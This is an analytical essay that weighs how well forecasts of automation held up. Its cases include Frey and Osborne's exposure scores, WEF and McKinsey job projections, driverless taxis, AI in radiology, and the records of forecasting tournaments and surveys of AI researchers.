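Employment grew by about 7% in the high-risk occupations and 11% in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The relationship was clearer across the full range of probabilities, with growth 6.6 percentage points lower in an occupation with a probability of 1 than in one with a probability of 0. But the probabilities accounted for only about 2% of the variation in growth.

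In 2003, economists had introduced a simpler way to sort jobs, by whether the work is routine and whether it is mental or manual. Employment in routine mental jobs, such as clerical work, grew by about 1% over the five years, compared with 11% or 12% in the other groups. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for these groups, the scores explained no further difference in job growth that they could distinguish from chance. Employment of personal care aides, an occupation scored as high-risk, nearly doubled.

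Five years is a short test of a claim about the next decade or two, and the economy was growing throughout. The OECD checked its own 14% estimate in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) and found a larger gap. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by an average of 6% across countries in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the safer half. This is better evidence that exposure scores are informative. However, food preparation assistants had the highest score, and their employment grew faster than that of any other occupation except computing professionals.

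The Bureau of Labor Statistics listed 27 occupations that popular works on automation had cited as examples of jobs at risk, and compared its own past projections for them with what happened. The table shows eight of the 27.

| Occupation | Change projected for 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |
| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% |
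| Paralegals and legal assistants | +26% | +14% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +13% | +9% |
| Cashiers | +4% | +3% |
| Journalists | −6% | −28% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |
| **All US occupations** | **+10%** | **+7%** |

As a group, the 27 occupations grew by 7.5%, close to the projected 7.8% and slightly faster than total employment, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. The bureau badly underestimated the fall in telemarketing jobs, which Frey and Osborne had ranked among the most automatable. This error supports their complaint that official projections lag behind technology, though telemarketing had already lost more than a third of its jobs in the previous decade. Many of the lost programmer jobs probably reappeared under other titles, such as software developer.

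The Bureau of Labor Statistics also calculated what a 47% loss of jobs over twenty years would involve. An occupation that shrinks by about a quarter per decade loses 44% of its jobs in two decades. Only 15% of occupations shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018, and they had held 9% of all jobs. Such a loss would have been a sharp break with recent history, and there was no sign of one by 2019. None of the three checks covers the period after ChatGPT's release, however, and employment of translators and customer service staff may not keep growing.

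### "Wasn't even a prediction"

Frey and Osborne wrote in 2018 that their study "wasn't even a prediction." They said that the 47% described what machines could technically do and that the study did not address the pace of automation. They drew a comparison with farming, which employed over 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. Someone in 1900 who judged that most farm jobs could be automated would have been right, yet mass unemployment did not follow.

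The original text partly supports Frey and Osborne's position that their 47% figure was not a forecast of job losses. *The Future of Employment* states, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." It lists wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance among the factors it leaves out. Critics who treat the 47% as a forecast of job losses, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics, are therefore misreading it.

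But the same study also made loosely dated forecasts of when automation would be deployed. Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Readers could treat the probabilities as "a rough timeline", in which the high-risk occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". Frey and Osborne also described two waves of automation with a plateau between them. The first wave would replace most workers in transport and logistics, most office support staff, and much of the labour in factories. Coelli and Borland say the plateau probably came from the method, because this kind of classifier tends to push probabilities towards 0 or 1 and leave few in the middle.

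Osborne and Frey also accepted credit for a successful prediction. The experts at the workshop had said that nobody could automate waiters' work, but the classifier predicted otherwise, and "it was proven right" when the restaurant chain Eatsa opened without waiters. Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019, and the United States still has about two million waiters. Their continued employment should also count as evidence when judging the prediction.

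The 47% figure is best read as an estimate of the share of jobs that technology could do, so later employment data cannot refute it. The surrounding text is best read as a forecast that workers would be replaced on a large scale, which had not happened by late 2026. The forecast covers two decades from 2013, so it could still come true by 2033.

### The 2023 reappraisal

In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne (2023) reviewed the bottlenecks to automation they had identified in their original study ten years earlier. They had expected work requiring creativity or social skill to remain safe, and had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers and architects as low risk. By 2023, chatbots and image generators could do parts of all these jobs. Frey and Osborne now thought that any task that could be done remotely could also be automated. They expected the jobs of telemarketers,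 travel agents and call centre operators to disappear.

Frey and Osborne otherwise still expected the same bottlenecks to limit automation. Jobs would continue to be protected if they relied on personal trust, original ideas or physical work in unpredictable places, "in the absence of major breakthroughs". Frey told Fortune (2023) that AI would be good at producing "sequels rather than breakthroughs". The two researchers did not expect widespread job losses. They worried more about pay, because AI helped beginners most and would bring more competition into skilled work. When Uber arrived in a city, for example, satellite navigation let drivers with little local knowledge compete with experienced ones, and hourly earnings fell by about 10%.

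They also predicted that people would probably not want much more content if AI made it cheaper, because people have limited time to consume it. This assumes a low elasticity in the formula above, so their optimism about total employment depended on writers and designers finding other work or accepting lower pay.

In their newer forecasts, Frey and Osborne suggested that language models might be close to their upper limit, and doubted that many companies would keep investing sums like the $100 million or more that GPT-4 cost to train. Both judgements were wrong within three years. In 2013 they had also put mathematicians in the safe group because the job consists of developing new principles, which AI's recent proofs have called into question. They could defend their forecasts by pointing to their condition about major breakthroughs, since the newer training methods could be described as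 breakthroughs. Their forecast that AI would not cause widespread job losses has held up much better so far.

### McKinsey and the World Economic Forum

Consultants and international bodies went further than Frey and Osborne by estimating how many jobs would be lost by a given year. In *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017), the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, estimated that automation could displace 400 million workers worldwide by 2030. Its estimates ranged from about 10 million in the slowest scenario to 800 million if companies adopted automation as fast as possible.

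McKinsey's analysts divided about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities, such as greeting customers or operating machinery, and judged which of them machines could do. They then estimated how long it would take to develop the technology, make it cheaper than labour and get companies to adopt it. This is more thorough than applying a threshold to whole occupations, because it includes the costs and delays that Frey and Osborne left out. McKinsey also estimated that rising incomes, health care, construction and other sources of demand could create 555 million to 890 million jobs by 2030, more than enough to make up for the losses, but headlines tended to omit this estimate.

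McKinsey's range of 10 million to 800 million people displaced by automation by 2030 reflects the uncertainty, but almost any outcome would fall within it. The middle estimate of 400 million is more useful. The analysts obtained it by converting hours of automated work into full-time jobs. No statistical office measures those hours, so nobody will be able to count the people automation displaced, even though employment figures for 2030 will show how many people have jobs.

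The World Economic Forum uses a simpler method. Every few years it asks large employers how many jobs of each kind they expect to add or cut over the next four or five years, then scales their answers up to a larger workforce.

| Report | Period | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015–2020 | 7.1 million | 2 million | −5.1 million |
| 2018 | 2018–2022 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million |
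| 2020 | 2020–2025 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million |
| 2023 | 2023–2027 | 83 million | 69 million | −14 million |
| 2025 | 2025–2030 | 92 million | 170 million | +78 million |

The net change has switched between loss and gain three times in five reports, partly because it is the difference between two large and uncertain numbers. In the 2020 report, losses 15% higher than expected would have erased the gain. The reports also cover different countries and causes, so the column should not be read as a trend. The 2018 and 2020 counts cover the changing division of labour between people and machines, while the two most recent also include effects of the green transition, ageing populations and slow growth.

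Three of the five due dates have passed, but it's still impossible to tell whether those forecasts came true, including the forecast of 75 million jobs lost by 2022. American employers alone record more than 60 million departures a year, counting people who resign, retire or lose their jobs, and the records don't identify which of them were replaced by a machine. The pandemic also disrupted employment at the end of the first forecast period, in the middle of the second and at the start of the third.

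Another of the Forum's forecasts can be checked because the Forum repeated the question. In 2018, employers said that machines did 29% of the hours of work in their companies and would do 42% by 2022. The 2023 report put the share at 34%, a rise of 5 percentage points instead of 13. In 2020, employers forecast 47% by 2025, but this can't be fairly compared with the 2025 result because that year's report added a category for work that people and machines do together. The Forum's job counts are based on answers from the same kind of employers who overestimated how quickly they would automate.

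### Young workers in exposed jobs

By 2026, researchers had several years of data from after the release of ChatGPT. They looked first at people starting their careers, because companies that need fewer workers often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and beginners tend to do the well-defined tasks that AI handles best. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

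Total employment figures can easily hide a gap like this. If workers in this age group hold 10% of the jobs in an occupation and their employment falls by 19%, total employment in the occupation falls by only 1.9%, which a little hiring of older workers could offset. French figures fit this pattern. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. The earlier checks of exposure scores used total employment by occupation, so they could have missed such an effect.

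These findings also depend on which exposure score researchers use. Exposure scores are capability forecasts, and they go out of date as quickly as any others. Frey and Osborne rated software engineers as low risk in 2013, but scores designed for language models put software development near the top. A student who used the 2013 scores to choose a safe career could have trained for a job that later scores rank among the most exposed.

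A high score also does not show that AI caused a fall in hiring. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians had fallen both in jobs exposed to AI and in jobs with little exposure to it.

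## Driverless cars and radiology

Exposure scores cover hundreds of occupations, which makes it hard to see where a particular forecast went wrong. Driving and radiology are easier to follow because forecasters gave dates for both, and by late 2026 machines were doing part of the work in each.

### From the left turn to the robotaxi

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that would be hard to computerise. They described a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic and found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could replace the driver's judgement. Programmers can't write down rules that no driver can state. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) traces this problem to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell"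 and also used driving as an example.

The doubt seemed well founded in March 2004, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert and none got further than about 7 miles along the 142-mile course. But five vehicles finished a similar race the next year, and by October 2010 Google's test cars had covered 140,000 miles with a person ready to take over. Engineers had got around Polanyi's problem by letting the cars learn from examples. Levy and Murnane gave no date, so nobody can strictly score their prediction. Like Dreyfus, they were right about the methods of the day, but readers who concluded that driving could never be automated soon turned out to be wrong.

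Forecasts then shifted in the opposite direction. The date the RAND panel gave in 1964 for car autopilots had mostly passed by the time companies began making their own promises. The table includes promises by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Ford, Google's driverless-car company Waymo, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as well as a forecast from *Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030* (Arbib and Seba, 2017), by the think tank RethinkX.

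| Source and date | Claim | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Rules for a left turn across traffic are hard to imagine | Driverless taxis make such turns every day |
| Brin, September 2012 | Ordinary people can experience driverless cars within five years | Some Phoenix families rode from 2017 with a safety driver; the public rode without one from October 2020 |
| Ford, August 2016 | Large numbers of taxis without steering wheels or pedals in 2021 | Never launched; Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
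| RethinkX, May 2017 | Self-driving electric fleets provide 95% of US passenger miles by 2030 | Not yet due, but the share is far below 1% |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis by about 2022, able to make a million trips a day | 4,488 cars of all models; more than half a million rides a week |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020; a small service began in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front seat |

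Brin's prediction came closest, but it was also the most modest. He predicted that some ordinary people would get a ride, a much weaker claim than that a million cars would be on the road, and Google could decide when to offer those rides.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuums, keeps a list of 20 predictions by industry executives. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that 18 of them were due by the end of 2025 and that none of those had come true. A more lenient judge might count a few as correct, because Brooks does not call a service driverless if remote staff help the cars. The 20 predictions are also not a random sample.

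RethinkX's forecast has four years left but is already almost certain to fail. RethinkX expected shared driverless cars to be so cheap that most people would stop using their own within ten years of regulatory approval. Waymo had driven a little over 220 million miles without a driver by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and 271.3 million by June, according to Waymo. That is about 50 million miles in three months, or 200 million a year, while Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year. To reach 95% of that total by the end of 2030, Waymo's annual mileage would have to grow about 15,000-fold, which means doubling every four months.

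### Why the cars came late

Ordinary driving turned out to be easier than handling the many situations that each occur rarely but that a large fleet meets every day. When a FedEx truck was unloading outside Brooks's house on a steep San Francisco street, an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past an overhanging load, and Brooks had to stand in its way three times. He suspects that a remote worker eventually told it to turn round.

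A rare event can also affect hundreds of cars at once. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. This procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, however, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. According to Brooks, waiting cars blocked junctions across the city.

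Evidence of safety takes a long time to collect because people crash so seldom. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they are safer than human drivers. If people cause λ deaths per mile, the chance that equally dangerous cars would cover n miles without one is

P = e^(−λn)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, driverless cars would have a 5% chance of covering about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo reached roughly that distance in mid-2026, 17 years after Google started the project. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars had by then been in fatal crashes, whoever was at fault, so 275 million miles isn't enough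 to show whether their death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

Regulators can also stop a service quickly. General Motors owned Cruise, the first company with a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. Cruise was not entirely open about what had happened. California suspended its permit, and GM closed the business in December 2024.

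Removing the driver saves less money than forecasters assumed. The cars need expensive sensors, depots, cleaners and remote staff. Brooks reports that Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. He thinks profits will depend mainly on how often people have to intervene. In 2025 the price-comparison app Obi found that Waymo's rides in San Francisco cost 30% to 40% more than Uber's or Lyft's.

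Finally, a company has to open a taxi service one city at a time, with local maps, test drives and permits, whereas it can release software everywhere overnight. Waymo served five American cities at the end of 2025 and promised to reach ten in 2026. By November it had 13 operating areas according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, or 15 according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo's one-year forecast was, if anything, too low, although its forecast for 2022 had been far too high.

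Growth in rides has been less steady. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025) noted that weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 and suggested that they could reach a million by early 2026 if growth continued at the same rate. In November 2026, Fortune reported only "more than half a million".

### Safer than people, and off the freeway

Waymo compares its crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injure anyone and 95% fewer that kill or seriously injure someone. The 95% figure is based on only about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

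An outside study largely supports this. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, covered 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. Lewinsky writes in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* that the study also found 81% fewer injury crashes, but that Austin was an exception to the overall result. The institute's president said the cars were safer "on a limited scale", which is fair, since they keep to places that Waymo has mapped and prepared for.

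Waymo's human benchmarks also leave out freeways, where its cars have had repeated safety incidents. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles, and it resumed freeway rides later in the year. In early November three cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near San Francisco, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department's spokesman told KQED that the repeated incidents posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city that had them.

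The company also filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, for which Waymo had already updated the software. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on a remedy.

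Software fixes do not always work. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), federal investigators are looking into self-driving cars that passed stopped school buses, in most cases after an update that should have prevented it.

All of this is consistent with the good safety record on city streets, because a car can crash much less often than people do and still make mistakes that almost no person would make. Regulators have to consider both the crash rate and these mistakes, so a forecaster who looks only at average crash rates will expect approval too soon.

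The effect of driverless vehicles on jobs is so far too small to measure. The United States still has about two million heavy truck drivers, and a few thousand driverless taxis in a dozen or so cities can't have changed national employment much. The people who expected driving jobs to disappear soon were relying on an incorrect forecast of how quickly driverless vehicles would be deployed.

### A cautious forecaster's record

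On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and he has scored them every January since. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. The table shows five of his predictions about cars, with the original dates as given in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

| Prediction | No earlier than | What happened |
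|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, with remote help |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within an area of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 13 to 15 areas in November 2026 |
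| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Less than 8.5% in 2025 |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a large area | 2027 (and by 2031) | No sign of it by mid-2026 |

Brooks was much closer than the executives. He says many people thought him very pessimistic in 2018, but he now thinks he was a little too optimistic overall. His clearest error on the pessimistic side is the prediction in the second row. In his 2025 update he wrote that San Francisco had a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He doesn't count it as a clear miss, because people help the cars remotely and the cars won't stop in some places where human drivers would.

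That defence is only partly convincing. In 2018 most people took "driverless" to mean needing no human help, so he can reasonably say that the promised technology has not arrived. But the prediction was about a taxi service, and passengers can now use one with nobody at the wheel. For someone deciding whether to invest in taxis, his date was badly wrong. To his credit, he has since agreed to count services with remote help towards the 50-city prediction, which makes it harder for him to be right.

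The form of Brooks's predictions also makes them less likely to fail. A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if something happens too soon, so it will usually be correct in a field where nearly everything is late. Only one of the 18 predictions in his table on cars also has a latest date. His 30% forecast for electric cars will count as correct whether they reach 30% in 2030, in 2060 or never. Brooks showed good judgement about which promises to distrust, but his record is much weaker evidence that he can tell when something will happen.

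### Hinton's advice to radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research helped make modern AI possible, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. This was a forecast about capability, with a deadline of 2021, or November 2026 at the latest. The advice also implied a forecast about employment, since it made sense only if hospitals would soon need far fewer radiologists.

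The capability forecast has held up fairly well for specific tasks. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the full results. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in much of Europe. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

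Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings, a reduction that follows almost directly from the design. If one mammogram in ten gets two readings and the others get one, 100 mammograms need 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer.

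The trial is strong evidence that AI helps radiologists, but it did not test AI alone, since at least one radiologist looked at every image. The saving would be smaller in the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

### Why the jobs stayed

American hospitals kept training radiologists and wanted more of them. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that diagnostic radiology training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, about 48% more than in 2015, or roughly 9% more after inflation. The New York Times found in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke, although it also used more than 250 AI models.

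Workloads grew as well. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists estimated that in 2024 the country had 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needed. Demand for CT and MRI scans rose by about 8% that year, while the workforce grew by less than 5%.

One reason is that reading scans is only part of the job. Mousa cites a study in which it took up 36% of radiologists' time, with the rest going to tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Even if AI did all the reading, a 56% rise in the number of scans would keep every radiologist busy (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56). When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists could work faster, and doctors ordered about 60% more scans between 2000 and 2008.

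AI has also fallen well short of taking over all the reading of scans. American regulators have approved hundreds of radiology programs, but most look for one or a few conditions in one type of scan, and some do noticeably worse at hospitals that didn't supply their training data. A doctor usually has to sign the report and is liable for mistakes. In a 2024 survey of European radiologists, about half said they used AI.

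Hinton later softened his position. In 2017 he told The New Yorker that radiologists would move from spotting patterns to work that needs more thought, though he still wanted to stop training new ones. In 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about timing but not direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together.

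His explanation fits the forecast about images better than it fits the advice about people's careers. Training a radiologist takes at least five years after medical school. If American hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, the first missing group would have been due to finish in 2022. By 2026 the country's shortage would have grown by about 5,000 radiologists, more than a tenth of the profession.

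## Probability forecasts from tournaments, surveys and benchmark trends

Hinton, Musk and most other people who gave dates for driverless cars and automated radiology did not attach probabilities to them, so nobody can measure how overconfident they were. In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same precisely worded events, and the organisers score every answer once they know the outcomes. Tournaments have regularly included questions about AI since 2021. Forecasters in them have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, whereas the driverless-car promises were too optimistic.

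### How a tournament works

Tournament organisers avoid vague wording by naming an event, a deadline and the source they will use to decide the outcome. For example, they might ask, "Will Waymo's website list at least 25 cities with public driverless rides on 31 December 2028?"

Each forecaster gives a probability and can change it until the question closes. Someone might say 30% in January and 70% in June, after Waymo announces ten new cities. Many tournaments average the score over the time a question is open, so if the event happens, a person who said 70% in January does better than one who waited for the news.

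The organisers also combine the answers. Suppose three people give probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30% to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The mean of their forecasts is 60%, which has a squared error of 0.16. The mean forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average score of the individual forecasts, though the best individual score may well be better. The forecasting platform Metaculus also gives more weight to people who have been right before, as Alexander explains in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

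Much of what is known about good forecasting comes from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament for the American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the most accurate participants, whom the project called superforecasters, were more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics, and spent more time deliberating and revising. Training in probability and working in teams also helped, and the evidence for both is good because the project assigned them at random. The evidence that frequent revision improves accuracy is weaker, since people who keep revising may simply be more diligent.

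### Tetlock's forecasts after 25 years

In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, specialists struggled to do better than well-informed people from other fields. Both groups had trouble beating forecasts that simply extended past rates of change. Nobody could score the last of the study's 25-year questions until 2022.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, analyzed forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about twenty candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes.

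On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else (lower is better). When specialists gave a country more than an even chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. The specialists also beat a forecast based on the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, expertise made no clear difference (0.097 for specialists, 0.092 for the others), and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with longer horizons.

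The scores look excellent partly because most of the events never happened. Forecasters answered "0%" to 65% of the questions, and always answering "0%" would have scored 0.12 on the 25-year nuclear questions. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, so a few good judgements had a large effect. Tetlock and his colleagues also chose subjects because they change slowly. Their results are evidence that some people can forecast 25 years ahead, but may not apply to AI, which changes much faster than national borders.

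Long-range forecasts also require people to add up risks correctly. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance of happening at least once in 25 years is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 41%

Tetlock's forecasters gave higher probabilities for longer periods, but when their starting probability was 10% or more, they mostly raised it by less than this formula requires.

### Why skill over months may not last for decades

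A forecaster can revise the answer to a six-month question every week and soon learns whether it was right, but may never learn the outcome of a 25-year question. Past frequencies are also a better guide to the next few months than to the distant future, when the conditions behind them may have changed. Some subjects become unpredictable quickly. Muehlhauser, for example, thinks probably nobody can predict better than chance which party will hold a majority two elections from now.

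A single rare event can also reverse a ranking of long-range forecasters. In 1997, specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, while the other forecasters gave 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better, but one nuclear attack would have given them the worse score.

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, has tested whether people who are accurate on short-term questions deserve more trust on long-term ones. In its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made both kinds of forecast. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions to come due had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100. A good short-term record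 therefore doesn't yet help anyone decide whether to trust an optimist or a pessimist about the long-term dangers of AI.

### Early forecasts of AI benchmarks

Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, suit tournaments because they produce numerical scores. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for the benchmarks MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. The central forecast was that the best model would score about 13% on MATH by June 2022, but it scored 50%. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the results were at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible. Steinhardt and the experts he talked to had also expected slower progress.

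Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament made similar errors. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the results that AI systems actually achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
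| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts were clearly better on AI, but these four results are not independent, because anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The superforecasters' caution helped them on other subjects. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the experts expected 0.60 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters seem to have generally expected less change than the experts, which works better when a technology stalls than when it speeds up.

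Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

### What AI researchers expected

In the largest surveys of AI researchers, respondents estimate when machines will reach particular milestones. Katja Grace, who later led AI Impacts, surveyed 352 researchers in 2016 and asked about 740 the same questions in 2022. Alexander compared the forecasts for 32 milestones with what had happened by 2023. The table shows seven of the milestones, with later results for the two in mathematics.

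| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 | First achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
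| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

In 2023, Alexander counted six milestones from the 2016 survey that had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six that were late, and he judged that the researchers had got the pace "just right". But milestones forecast for 2051 or 2066 could not yet be late, so they could enter the count only by arriving early. The two mathematical milestones forecast for those years have since arrived, about 26 and 40 years early.

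The 2022 survey's forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the researchers expected, and none arrived on time or late. For eight of the nine, the researchers had put the chance of such an early date below 10%. Three of the nine, including the victory at poker, had already happened when the survey went out. ChatGPT, released about three months later, achieved five more that researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

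Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. The median dates would have moved back six years between the surveys if everyone did this, and would have stayed the same if nobody did, unless researchers had learned something new. The median shift was three years. The explanation is unproven, because most respondents to the second survey hadn't answered the first and the response rate was only about 20%.

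Small changes in wording also produced very different forecasts of human-level AI. In a 2016 survey, the median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2138.

The gap between the two forecasts remained in the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date by which machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047, while the median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Many respondents may never have thought carefully about either date, and the same may have been true of the researchers polled in 1972. This is more likely than that respondents allowed extra time for companies to adopt the machines, because the questions were about what would be possible.

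In December 2024, after two years of rapid progress, the researchers were still too cautious about mathematics. In another survey, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Less than two years later, AI helped prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

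Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and took part in a forecasting panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which put the same questions to superforecasters, AI experts and the public. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

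| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
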